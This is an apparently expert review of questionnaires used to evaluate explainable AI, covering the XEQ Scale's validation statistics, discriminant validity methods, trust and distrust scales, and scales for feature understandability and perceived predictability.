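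The final scale omits most of the interaction items. The 14 discarded items include those on adjusting the level of detail, asking for more detail, and being able to express all one's explanation needs. Three Engagement items remain, on whether the explanations were consistent, whether they arrived in good time, and whether the experience progressed sensibly. The first two closely resemble items in the System Causability Scale. Although the scale was built for conversations, it has no item on whether users could ask the questions they wanted.

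The rewording may also have made some items worse. One draft item read that the experience "showed me how accurate the system is". Its apparent successor reads that the information "showed me that the AI system performs well". People who learn from an explanation that the system performs poorly would agree with the first statement but disagree with the second. Other items cover trust in the AI system and confidence in using it, so the total score partly measures what people think of the system being explained.

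### The content validity index

Wijekoon and colleagues selected the items using the *content validity index* (CVI), the share of experts who rate an item as relevant. They counted both "somewhat relevant" and "extremely relevant" as relevant. An item that 10 of the 13 experts rate as relevant scores 10/13, or 0.77, and one that 11 rate as relevant scores 0.85.

The usual minimum is 0.78, which *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) suggests for panels of three or more. With 13 experts, an item needs eleven votes to reach it. Wijekoon and colleagues set their minimum at 0.75 so that they could examine borderline items in the pilot. This kept in four items that had ten votes each.

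This was a reasonable decision. The CVI doesn't allow for agreement by chance, but a *modified kappa* does. *Development and initial validation of a modular life-course health education and science* gives the formula, in which $P_c$ is the probability that exactly this many experts would choose "relevant" if they all tossed coins. For ten votes out of 13,

$$P_c = \binom{13}{10} \times 0.5^{13} = 0.035, \qquad k^* = \frac{0.769 - 0.035}{1 - 0.035} = 0.76$$

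which is above the usual minimum of 0.74. One of the four borderline items is "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs", which is almost word for word what the scale is supposed to measure. In the pilot it correlated more strongly with the total score than any other item did (0.85). The usual threshold would have removed it.

For the scale as a whole, the average CVI of the 18 items is 0.88, slightly below the recommended 0.90. Only four items received votes from all 13 experts, so the rate of *universal agreement* is 4/18, or 0.22, against a recommended 0.80. This second shortfall looks worse than it is because, as *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* points out, universal agreement can understate validity in larger panels. If every expert had a 95% chance of recognising a relevant item, a panel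 of three would be unanimous 86% of the time, and a panel of 13 only 51%.

### A pilot with recorded conversations

The pilot had 238 participants and used two invented applications. CourseAssist is a chatbot that recommends courses, and 138 students rated it. AssistHub is a website that explains decisions on welfare claims. The 100 people who rated it had living conditions that might lead someone to claim welfare, such as a large household in social housing and little or no paid work.

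Each application had a good and a bad version, and each participant saw one of the two, chosen at random. The bad versions offered less variety, gave explanations that suited neither the user's question nor their level of knowledge, and did little to encourage interaction.

Participants watched a recording and imagined themselves as the user instead of using either system, so someone else had chosen all the questions. This suits an experiment because everyone in a group sees the same thing, but it removes the personal control that distinguishes a conversation from a fixed text. It also makes some items hard to answer, such as whether explanations arrived "in a timely and efficient manner", because the video's playback speed was adjustable.

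Cronbach's alpha was 0.956, which for 18 items corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.55. The good versions had a mean total of 70.96 out of 90, or 3.9 per item, and the bad versions had a mean total of 57.97, or 3.2 per item. Even the deliberately bad versions therefore scored slightly above neutral on average.

These figures probably come from 203 participants rather than all 238. An earlier version of the paper, *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality Grounded in Psychometric Theory* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024), gives the same alpha, means and p-values for 203 participants, to the last decimal place. Adding 35 people would almost certainly have changed at least some of these values.

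### How large was the difference?

Wijekoon and colleagues report a Cohen's $d$ of 1.76 between the good and bad versions. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and 0.8 is considered large. The paper's other results don't support a value of 1.76.

An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of $1.13 \times 10^{-9}$. Across the two applications, 118 people saw a good version and 120 a bad one. With groups of that size, this p-value corresponds to a $t$ of about 6.34, and

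$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}} = 6.34 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{118} + \frac{1}{120}} \approx 0.82$$

A $d$ of 1.76 would require a $t$ of about 13.6 and a p-value below $10^{-30}$. If the figures come from the original 203 people, the same calculation gives a $d$ of 0.90.

The researchers also trained a program to predict from a person's 18 answers which version they had seen. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the best cutoff on the total score classifies a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of people correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 66% for a $d$ of 0.82 and 81% for a $d$ of 1.76. A program that has to learn 18 weights from a modest sample should do slightly worse than the best cutoff, so 63% fits the smaller effect well.

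A third result supports the same conclusion. The paper gives the mean for the bad versions as 57.97 ± 1.84 without defining the 1.84. If it is the standard error of the difference between the two means, dividing that difference, 12.99, by 1.84 gives a test statistic of 7.06. This corresponds almost exactly to the p-value of $1.63 \times 10^{-12}$ that the paper reports for a second, more elaborate test. In that case, $d$ would be between 0.9 and 1.0, depending on the sample size. The source of the 1.76 is unclear.

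The corrected effect is still large, and the scale clearly separates the good versions from the bad, but a study planned around the uncorrected effect would recruit too few people. Six or seven people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference if $d$ were 1.76, but at 0.82 it takes about 25 per group. A real comparison would need even more, because two explanation systems that a bank would seriously consider are likely to be much closer in quality than these recordings.

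This known-groups evidence has the same weakness as Hoffman's test with good and bad texts, because the bad versions had four faults at once.

### The same people four weeks later

Thirty-five students rated CourseAssist twice, four weeks apart. Their two total scores correlated at 0.76 (95% confidence interval about 0.57 to 0.87). The paper also reports an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) of 0.86, which it describes as strong consistency.

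The two coefficients look like separate pieces of evidence, but the second appears to be the first in another form. An ICC can describe either a single sitting or the more reliable average of two sittings. The formula printed in the paper is for a single sitting. That version can't be higher than the ordinary correlation, so it can't be 0.86 here. The reliability of the average, assuming that scores vary equally in both sittings, is

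$$\frac{2 \times 0.756}{1 + 0.756} = 0.86$$

This matches the reported value. Since nearly everyone who uses the scale will ask people once, 0.76 is the relevant figure.

The retest reliability of 0.76 is respectable, but too low to support strong conclusions from one person's score. The t-test implies that totals have a standard deviation of about 16 points. At that reliability, a person's total would change by chance from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of about 11 points, nearly as much as the 13-point difference between the good and bad versions. These fluctuations mostly cancel out in group averages. The retest also covered only students and one application, so the stability of welfare applicants' scores is unknown.

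### One factor or four dimensions

Wijekoon and colleagues conclude that the scale has one overarching factor, supported by the four dimensions. The evidence for a single factor is fairly good, because the eigenvalues drop sharply after the first and then level off, and all 18 items load on one factor at 0.59 or more. The mixture of good and bad versions in the data explains little of this. Based on the reported means, it adds only about 0.1 to the average correlation between items.

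The research team assigned each item to a dimension by consensus before the pilot, rather than deriving the dimensions from the answers, and some items could easily fit another dimension. "The information presented during the experience was clear" belongs to learning, while the item on whether the information was understandable belongs to utility. The item on building trust also belongs to learning, but *Tell me more*, by the same group, had counted trust under utility. That study had only three dimensions and included users' goals in utility, whereas the XEQ Scale has a separate fulfilment dimension. The task and the goal of an explanation can be much the same, as for a refused applicant who wants to know how to get the loan.

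The team then tested its assignment of items to dimensions with a confirmatory factor analysis, and every item loaded on its assigned dimension at 0.5 or more. This is weak evidence that the assignment is correct.

Eight of the 18 loadings are greater than 1, and the highest is 1.16. With one factor per item, a standardised loading can't exceed 1 in a sound solution, since 1.16 would mean that the factor accounts for 135% of the item's variance. The loadings are probably unstandardised, meaning they are expressed in points on the answer scale. If so, the threshold of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, because recording the same answers from 0 to 100 would make the loadings 25 times as large.

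Even correct standardised loadings would not show that the dimensions are distinct. If all 18 items measured a single attribute, the researchers could sort them alphabetically into four groups and still find high loadings in every group. But the correlations between the four factors would then be close to 1, and the four-factor model would fit hardly better than a one-factor model. The results section includes neither the correlations nor any fit indices.

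Separate subscores would need both kinds of evidence from new respondents, but the existing data could provide a first check. If the scale measures only one thing, the learning and engagement scores should correlate at about 0.81, given the average inter-item correlation of 0.55. A clearly lower correlation would suggest that the two scores contain different information.

A further experiment could introduce the four faults one at a time. Making the explanations too technical should lower learning more than engagement, while removing the prompts that invite further questions should lower engagement more than learning. If every fault lowered all four scores by similar amounts, there would be no reason to report the scores separately.

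### Scores in use

The lack of evidence for the subscores matters because the scoring method depends on them. To score a system, Wijekoon and colleagues average the answers within each dimension and then combine the four averages. If the dimensions have equal weights, an engagement item counts twice as much as a utility item, because engagement has three items and utility has six. In an invented example with five respondents, the system score for the 2024 version is 3.16, while the mean of the respondents' average scores is 3.29. This small gap comes only from how the team grouped the items, but it could reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

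*iSee* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that already uses the subscores. It recommends combinations of explanations to developers based on earlier cases, and records the mean score on each dimension as the outcome of each case. If the four scores are strongly correlated, a developer who picks a case for its high engagement score is mostly picking one that people liked in general.

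A designer can often rely on the answers to a single item. The paper describes a hypothetical manager at an insurance company who finds that sales staff give low scores for utility, especially for the item on completing their task. She adds another type of explanation and the scores improve. She would have made the same decision from the answers to that one item, averaged over enough staff.

The pilot also did not include any other questionnaire. Wijekoon and colleagues explain that no existing scale measures the quality of an XAI experience, and that they took some of their items from the closest one, the System Causability Scale. They therefore had good reason not to expect independent confirmation from that scale, but they could still have included measures of something different, such as general usability or trust in AI, to show whether the XEQ Scale captures more than a good overall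 impression.

In both versions of the paper, the researchers say they are planning pilots with two medical systems, one that detects fractures in X-ray images and one that predicts liver disease from CT scans. They do not seem to have published results from either. The *iSee* paper describes a fracture system with clinicians among its intended users but includes no ratings from them. The medical pilots would be a harder test than the recordings, especially if the clinicians asked the system their own questions, because each would then be rating a different conversation.

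## Do the separate scores measure separate facets?

The XEQ Scale paper does not report how strongly the scale's four dimensions correlate, but other studies have reported this for similar scores. In a study of explanations for fake product reviews, people's answers about satisfaction, understanding, trust and two other qualities were almost interchangeable. Conversely, in research on trust in AI, a questionnaire meant to measure one thing turned out to have two factors. Both results may be due as much to how people fill in questionnaires as to what they think of the AI.

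### Two tests of discriminant validity

In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) write that two measures meant to capture different constructs have discriminant validity if their correlation is low enough after correction for measurement error. Without the correction, two scores that measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.70, would correlate at only 0.70, because random error hides some of their overlap.

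The *heterotrait–monotrait ratio* (HTMT) makes this correction using nothing but the correlations between items. ("Trait" here means a construct or facet.) For facets $A$ and $B$, the researcher divides the average correlation between items from different facets by the average correlation between items from the same facet:

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{AA}\,\bar r_{BB}}}$$

In the six-item loan questionnaire, the three clarity items correlate at 0.7 with one another, and so do the three usefulness items. A clarity item and a usefulness item correlate at 0.2, so HTMT is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. HTMT estimates the correlation between the two factors, which here is also 0.29. This is well below the usual limit of 0.85 or 0.90, so clarity and usefulness are clearly distinct.

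If the items from different groups correlated at 0.65 instead, HTMT would be 0.65/0.7, or 0.93. Applicants who found the letter clear would nearly always find it useful too, and the two scores would contain almost the same information. Cronbach's alpha does not show this overlap, since it is 0.88 for each three-item score in both cases.

HTMT assumes that all the items of a facet have equal loadings, which is rarely true. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) proposes a version that doesn't need this assumption but works only if all the correlations are positive.

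The older *Fornell–Larcker criterion* compares the correlation between two factors with a measure based on their loadings. A factor's *average variance extracted* (AVE) is the mean of its squared loadings, which is the share of its items' variance that the factor explains. Two factors pass if the square root of each one's AVE is higher than the correlation between them. In the loan example, every loading is 0.84, so the AVE is 0.70 and its square root is 0.84. The factors pass if their correlation is 0.29 and fail if it is 0.93.

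The Fornell–Larcker criterion mixes item quality with the distinctness of the factors, because it allows a higher correlation between factors when their items have higher loadings. With loadings of 0.70, two factors that correlate at 0.75 fail. With loadings of 0.95, two factors that correlate at 0.93 pass, although they are much harder to tell apart. The criterion can also miss obvious cases. In simulations by HTMT's developers, it detected that a single construct had been split into two only about 15% of the time. They analysed the data with partial least squares, which tends to overestimate loadings.

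Any such limit also reduces discriminant validity to a yes or no, when it is a matter of degree. Rönkkö and Cho reviewed three organisational research journals and found no study that treated it as a matter of degree. For the bank, the difference between ratios of 0.50 and 0.95 matters a great deal, while the difference between 0.84 and 0.86 hardly matters.

### Five qualities that people rated as one

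*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* compared two explanations of why an AI system had classified a product review as genuine or fake. One was a short text by ChatGPT listing reasons such as contradictions in the reviewer's story. The other highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier's decision. Each of 166 people saw both explanations for six reviews and answered 13 items per review. Every item compared the two explanations, with five options from "much better" for the text to "much better" for the highlighting.

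The items covered six constructs, each with an alpha between 0.71 and 0.88. The HTMT values were as follows.

| | Satisfaction | Understandability | Trust | Decision support | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 0.99 | | | | |
| Trust | 0.95 | 0.97 | | | |
| Decision support | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | | |
| Persuasiveness | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 | |
| Cognitive load | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

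All ten ratios among the first five constructs are above 0.85, and seven are above 0.90. The same ten pairs also fail the Fornell–Larcker criterion.

The researchers acknowledged this and suspected a *halo effect*, in which a general liking affects every answer. One of their two reasons for still analysing the six constructs separately was that each was reliable and its items agreed with one another. But that doesn't justify separating them, because in the loan example alpha was 0.88 whether or not the facets were distinct.

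Their other reason was that earlier research treats the constructs as conceptually distinct and relevant to design. Understanding and trust are different ideas, since someone can understand an explanation and conclude from it that the system is unreliable. But Rönkkö and Cho define discriminant validity as a feature of a measure, not of a construct. The conceptual difference is a good reason to write items that capture it, but these items didn't. Some of them fit two constructs. For example, feeling more confident in classifying the review counts as decision support, but it could equally indicate trust.

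The researchers point out that the overlap does not undermine their main result, because people preferred the text on every construct. However, five of the six constructs are nearly the same, so the six significant results are not six separate pieces of evidence.

The overlap undermines any ranking of the text's benefits, and the researchers call theirs provisional. On a scale from −2 to 2, the text's average advantage was 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.04 for persuasiveness. That gap need not reflect two different benefits. Two measures of the same thing can correlate perfectly and still give different numbers, as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do. People may agree less readily that an explanation "convinced" them than that it satisfied them.

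Researchers studying trust in AI have handled similar overlaps differently. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested an eleven-item trust scale with three theoretical parts. Two of them, benevolence and integrity, correlated at 0.966. This was higher than the square root of the average variance extracted (AVE) for either part (0.81 and 0.90), so the researchers merged them. The two-factor model fit almost as well as the three-factor model, with a CFI of 0.955 compared with 0.957.

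*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) surveyed 455 people for its exploratory analysis and found that two integrity items and two of the three benevolence items loaded mainly on the same factor as competence. The researchers removed all four, which produced a cleaner structure but left the scale with no items written to measure integrity. That is a loss if integrity is part of trust. Merging the overlapping facets would have kept the content and given up only the claim to separate scores, so it would have been the better choice both here and in the fake-review study.

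### 996 ratings from 166 people

The significance tests in the fake-review study treated six rounds from 166 people as 996 independent ratings. Someone who prefers written reasons will probably prefer them in every round, so the later rounds add less information than new participants would. In the worst case, where everyone gave the same answers in all six rounds, the test statistics would be too large by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4. Correcting for this would reduce the satisfaction statistic from 40.2 to 16.4 and the cognitive load statistic from 21.0 to 8.6. Both would still be highly significant, so the evidence that participants preferred the text would hold.

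The repetition is a bigger problem for separating the constructs. If a person's overall preference makes their answers correlate, six rounds record that preference six times, and the extra ratings do little to separate it from the facets. It would be more informative to analyse changes within each person, testing whether a participant who finds one text clearer than the others also finds that text more trustworthy.

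Cognitive load is the only score in the table that differs much from the others. The difference may be real, because some participants found the texts too long and a few liked the highlighting for its speed. But the two cognitive-load items are also the only negatively keyed ones, where choosing the text meant that it took *more* effort. Any participants who liked the text and kept clicking on its side would have answered these items wrongly.

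A rough calculation shows how much misreading could matter. If effort were the exact opposite of understandability, but participants reversed 18% of their effort ratings by mistake, the text's average advantage would fall from 1.31, the value for understandability, to 0.83, the value reported for cognitive load. The strength of the correlation between the effort and understandability ratings would drop from 1 to about 0.45. Misread items could therefore explain much of the separation, although the researchers had already excluded 26 people who failed attention checks. An item asking which explanation was *easier* to take in would have helped to show whether they do.

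### From one trust factor to two

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA) in 2000, and it is now the most common trust questionnaire in AI research. Seven of its 12 items express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Its developers found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension.

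In 2023, a research group in Basel tested the TPA on AI, along with the eight-item trust scale from Hoffman's group, which they called the TXAI. The TXAI was sound after they dropped one item. The TPA was acceptable only after they dropped two items and treated trust and distrust as separate factors. The study covered only one low-risk system, which estimated property values and always performed well.

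The same group then preregistered a larger study, fixing their hypotheses and methods in advance. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one trustworthy system and one untrustworthy system. The untrustworthy car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the untrustworthy chatbot claimed that 50 was bigger than 5,000. Participants completed the TPA after each video.

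| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.887 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| Trust and distrust | 0.952 | 0.103 | 0.051 |

A model with separate trust and distrust factors fits the data much better than a one-factor model, but its RMSEA of 0.103 is still well above the usual limit of 0.06, so it doesn't fully fit either. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and never combine them into a total.

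*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) made the opposite recommendation based on a similar result. It tested the TPA in two studies with 270 people each and also found two factors. The researchers could not rule out that reverse scoring had produced the two factors, or that both reflected a broader trust factor. They kept the total score, partly because its alpha was 0.94, although a scale with two factors can also have a high alpha.

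Their short version of the scale provides better evidence. It has only three items, all positive, yet it predicted people's intention to use an AI assistant about as well as the full 12-item scale did. In one study its standardised regression weight was 0.75, against 0.83 for the full scale, and in another it did slightly better. The distrust items therefore seem to add little to predictions of intention. They might still help predict what people actually do, which neither study measured.

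### Distrust or negative wording

*Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) collects the theoretical arguments for treating distrust as a separate construct from trust. Some theorists link trust to hope and confidence and distrust to fear and cynicism, which are not simple opposites. People can also feel trust and distrust at the same time. For example, someone may trust a chatbot to write an email but distrust its chess moves. However, two trust scores, one for emails and one for chess, would describe this example just as well.

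A better argument for scoring trust and distrust separately is that a single trust score may be equally low for someone who has never used a chatbot and someone it has often misled. The first person knows too little to have much reason to trust or distrust it, while the second has low trust and high distrust. The first needs experience with the chatbot, whereas the second needs a better chatbot. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, call for standardised measures that keep trust and distrust separate.

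Critics doubt that existing measures can distinguish distrust from trust. Scharowski and Perrig recount an objection by Schoorman and colleagues that researchers who studied distrust had merely reversed the items for trust. In the TPA, every distrust item is negative and every trust item is positive, so content and keying overlap even more than in the two SSE factors. Scharowski and Perrig also cite a finding that a second factor can appear if just 10% of respondents are careless. People with no strong opinion may also agree mildly with both kinds of item, which is reasonable but makes opposites look unrelated.

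In the larger study, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, or −0.77 after correcting for unreliability (dividing by the square root of the product of their alphas, 0.94 and 0.88). The corrected correlation is within the HTMT limits but roughly borderline by the Fornell–Larcker criterion, because the published loadings imply that the square root of the distrust factor's AVE is 0.77, about the same size as the correlation.

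Scharowski and colleagues also correlated the trust and distrust scores with the emotions participants felt while watching the videos. If distrust were just the reverse of trust, the correlations in each row below should be equal in size.

| | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Negative emotions | −0.32 | 0.46 |

The correlations differ in size, and Scharowski and colleagues take this as support for two constructs. But a habit of choosing high numbers on every scale would produce the same pattern, because it raises all four correlations. Suppose it raises each by 0.1. Without it, positive emotions would correlate at 0.31 with trust and −0.27 with distrust, and negative emotions at −0.42 with trust and 0.36 with distrust. For each kind of emotion, the two correlations would then be nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

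A habit of that size could also account for the gap between trust and distrust. Without it, their correlation would be −0.80, and the reliable part of each score would shrink by 0.1 as well. The corrected correlation would then be

$$\frac{-0.80}{\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.78}} = -0.99$$

This shows that the two factors could easily be a product of how people use answer scales, but it does not prove that participants had such a habit. The correlations with situational trust, a separate questionnaire about the specific system, show less sign of it. They were 0.85 for trust and −0.78 for distrust.

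Scharowski and colleagues concede that wording is a possible explanation and defend the distinction mainly on theoretical grounds. Theory can justify measuring distrust separately, but it can't show that these five items do so. The case for the six constructs in the fake-review study has the same gap. For now, it seems reasonable to report both scores, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, without treating the distrust score as proof that distrust exists independently of trust.

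### Separating facets from answering habits

Reverse-scored items can split one construct into two factors. When a rater's overall impression of an explanation influences their answers to every item, known as the halo effect, several facets merge into one. Pooling ratings of good and bad explanations also makes facets look alike, and this could have produced the single factor in the ten-item study from Dublin. Researchers have a different model for each problem.

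A *method-factor model* adds a factor for the wording. For a negatively keyed item $j$,

$$x_j = \lambda_j \eta + m_j M + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\eta$ is the construct and $M$ is the response to negative wording. Positively keyed items depend only on $\eta$. If the items no longer need a second content factor once $M$ is in the model, the split was probably due to wording.

The TPA's items do not allow such a test. Suppose a distrust item loads at 0.80 on the distrust factor, which correlates at −0.77 with trust. In a method-factor model, the same item loads at −0.62 on trust and 0.51 on the extra factor. Both models predict the same answers, so the data cannot show whether the extra factor is distrust or wording.

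To test whether people's answers group by content or by wording, researchers could write items about suspicion in both directions, such as "I am suspicious of the AI" and "I see no reason to be suspicious of the AI", and do the same for confidence. If answers group by content, the two suspicion items will belong to one factor with opposite signs. If they group by wording, the second suspicion item will belong to the same factor as the positive statements about confidence.

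Reversed items are still useful in a total score. The trust scale from Hoffman's group already had one negative item, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reversed three others to reduce the effect of people's tendency to agree. With four items in each direction, that tendency largely cancels out of the total, though it would not cancel out of separate scores for the positive and negative items.

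A *bifactor model* suits halo. Each item loads on a general factor and on one specific factor for its facet, and all the factors are uncorrelated. If we assume that the general factor affects clarity and usefulness equally in the loan example, the model divides the variance of the three-item clarity score as follows.

| HTMT with usefulness | General factor | Clarity only | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
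| 0.29 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.93 | 81% | 6% | 12.5% |

With an HTMT of 0.93, the clarity score contains only half as much information specific to clarity as it does error. A bank that reported this score separately would mostly be reporting general approval again. We have to assume the effects are equal because two facets are too few to estimate them separately, as with the weights of the SSE score.

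A large general factor can appear without a halo, because if the bank's better letters really are both clearer and more useful, the two ratings should rise together. To test for a halo, the bank could add a friendlier greeting to the letter and see whether ratings of clarity and completeness go up.

Suppose half the applicants get a good letter and half a bad one, and the good letter scores 1.8 standard deviations higher on every item, about the same gap as for trust in the Basel study. Pooling the two groups would then raise the HTMT of 0.29 to 0.67. If two facets had a ratio of 0.70 among readers of the same letter, pooling would raise it to 0.86, and they would fail the stricter limit.

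Researchers can avoid this with a *within-condition model*, which subtracts each condition's average from the answers before calculating correlations. In the Basel study, whether the system was trustworthy accounted for 45% of the variance in trust and 41% of the variance in distrust. The pooled correlation is the sum of a part between conditions and a part within them, so the correlation within conditions, $r_w$, follows from

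$$-0.70 = -\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.41} + r_w\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.59}$$

which gives about −0.47. Pooling therefore made trust and distrust look more like opposites than they were among people who had seen the same kind of system, and cannot be what produced the two factors. The lower figure doesn't settle the matter in favour of distrust, though. Average trust in the untrustworthy systems was about 2 on a scale that starts at 1, and ratings so close to the bottom leave little room for people to differ.

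Correlations within conditions also reflect only differences among people, so they cannot show whether clearer letters tend to be more useful. To find out, a bank would need ratings of many letters, perhaps thirty. It could then calculate one correlation among applicants who had read the same letter and another among the letters' average scores. Clarity and usefulness might correlate very strongly among applicants but less strongly across letters, in which case the bank would have good reason to report both.

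## Which narrower perceptions have validated questionnaires?

Splitting a broad rating into facets works only if people's answers distinguish between the facets, and often they don't. Researchers can instead define one narrow perception precisely and write a questionnaire for that alone. For example, a bank may only want to know whether applicants understand the term "credit score", or whether they feel able to predict its next decision. Researchers have built at least five such questionnaires. Most have more published evidence than the general questionnaires, but several measure much the same perception under different names.

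### Understanding the inputs

The Feature Understandability Scale by Rossberg and colleagues has the narrowest subject, a single input (or *feature*) such as debt or credit score. It measures how well people feel they understand what the feature means and why it might help predict the outcome. They can answer before a model or explanation exists.

The forms for numerical and categorical features each have two factors. The first, understanding and measurement, includes items such as "I know what this feature represents" and has five items in the numerical form and six in the categorical form. The second, the relation between feature and outcome, has the same three items in both forms, including "I think that the feature is important for the outcome".

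The researchers interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups and ran a pilot with 89 people. They then had 1,440 people each rate three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending. They used half the people for an exploratory factor analysis and the other half for a confirmatory one. In the exploratory half, the two factors correlated at 0.53 for numerical features and 0.66 for categorical ones. In the confirmatory half, a one-factor model fit much worse than the two-factor model, with an SRMR of 0.185 against 0.034 on the numerical form. Because each person had rated several features, they repeated the analysis with one rating per person and got almost the same loadings.

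The numerical form fits poorly on one index, with an RMSEA of 0.092, above the researchers' own limit of 0.08. They attribute this to having few degrees of freedom and a five-point answer scale. Few degrees of freedom make the RMSEA erratic in small samples, but this analysis had about 1,200 ratings, and the whole 90% confidence interval (0.081 to 0.103) is above the limit. Another possible cause is that answers to near-duplicate items, such as "I know what this feature measures" and "I know what this feature represents", correlate more strongly than the factor predicts.

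The second factor is also closer to approval than to understanding. One of its three items is "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome", and another is about whether the feature *should* be used. Someone in a focus group had suggested asking whether a feature was fair, with postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example of an unfair one, but the researchers left this out because fairness is not part of understanding. An applicant who knows exactly why a bank might use postcodes but objects to it would give postcodes a low score on this factor. The first factor is therefore the better measure of understanding.

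### Choosing which features to mention

Suppose the bank's model relies on the "consolidated risk marker" from the chatbot example, and applicants give it a low score. The bank could retrain the model without the marker, using inputs that people understand, such as debt. It could also keep the marker in the model but leave it out of the letter, though the letter would then omit a real reason for the refusal, a drawback Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge. Or it could keep the marker and explain it better. If the score is low on the first factor, the bank should define the marker, and if it is low on the second, the bank should explain why the marker matters.

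*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the first option on two public datasets. One is used to predict which customers will leave a phone company, and the other to predict from medical measurements whether someone smokes. About 30 people rated how understandable each feature was. A program then picked the eight or nine most informative features and kept the five that people understood best. A comparison model used the five most informative features regardless of ratings. In the medical data, age and weight replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine.

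Balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between the two models on either dataset. Limiting the models to five features seems to have reduced balanced accuracy by much more. On the medical data, models with all 24 features averaged 83.1%, compared with about 75.5% for both five-feature models.

The resulting explanations did not get clearly better ratings. Fifty-nine people rated both kinds of explanation on a scale from 10 to 50. Those with the more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data, and neither difference was significant. But when another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one they understood better, they picked the version with the more understandable features in 185 of 300 choices for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the medical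 data, both well above chance.

The rating scale, a shortened version of Vilone and Longo's twelve-item 2023 questionnaire, may be partly to blame. Rossberg and colleagues write that this scale "has not been psychometrically validated", although Longo, who co-wrote both papers, had earlier called it valid.

With 30 ratings per feature, the ranking of features is also rough. If people's ratings of a feature have a standard deviation of 0.8, two features have to differ by about 0.4 points before the gap is clear, but in each dataset all the features fell within about one point of each other. A bank could safely use such scores to find the few worst features, but not to rank twenty of them exactly.

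### Predicting the system and following its workings

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) measure how far users feel able to predict what a system will do. An applicant may understand every word in the bank's letter and still have no idea how its system would treat a second application. In the paper's theory, users may feel unable to predict a system because they have seen too little of it (epistemic predictability) or because it behaves inconsistently (aleatory predictability), just as someone who knows all about dice still can't predict a throw. Effective predictability is the overall feeling that results.

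The scale has two items for each part, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". Schuff and colleagues began with 60 items and cut them to twelve with help from six experts and 25 crowdworkers. Then 200 people rated a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how random the decisions were. Differences between the versions accounted for 25% of the variance in scores, which is good known-groups evidence.

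Schuff and colleagues used the same 200 responses to choose the final six items and to test their structure, so the fit statistics probably overstate somewhat how well the models fit. A one-factor model fit very well (CFI = 0.997, RMSEA = 0.045), and a three-factor model fit hardly better. They recommend averaging all six items but keep the three subscores as an option. The subscores correlated at 0.88 to 0.90, or 0.97 to 1.01 after correcting for their unreliability, so they were effectively one score in these data. They might correlate less strongly in other circumstances, such as when someone has used an erratic system for years.

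A second study, also with 200 people, used a real but simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Participants saw 20 of its decisions, predicted its decisions on new reviews, and filled in the questionnaire. Making the program more random worsened participants' predictions but did not lower their predictability scores. Overall, the scores barely correlated with the number of correct predictions (r = 0.05), and were modestly linked to it only in a statistical model that also included trust and other measures. The scale therefore measures people's confidence in their predictions rather than their accuracy.

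The older Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale measures predictability, along with transparency and understandability, using two items for each (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness*). It adapts *situation awareness*, a person's ability to perceive what is going on, understand it, and anticipate what comes next. Two of the items, translated from German, are "It was transparent to me what information the system collected" and "The system's information processing was predictable to me".

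The SIPA scale was tested with 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and 230 users of Spotify. Cronbach's alpha was 0.93 and 0.91, respectively, and scores correlated with trust at 0.53 and 0.30. The results include no factor analysis, so the division into three facets remains an assumption, and the total score is safer to use than the facet scores. Known-groups evidence comes from *Mirror Eyes* (2025), in which 33 people rated two displays for a robot's eyes. On SIPA's six-point scale, the display designed to show more of the robot's information processing scored 4.9, and the plain eyes scored 3.42.

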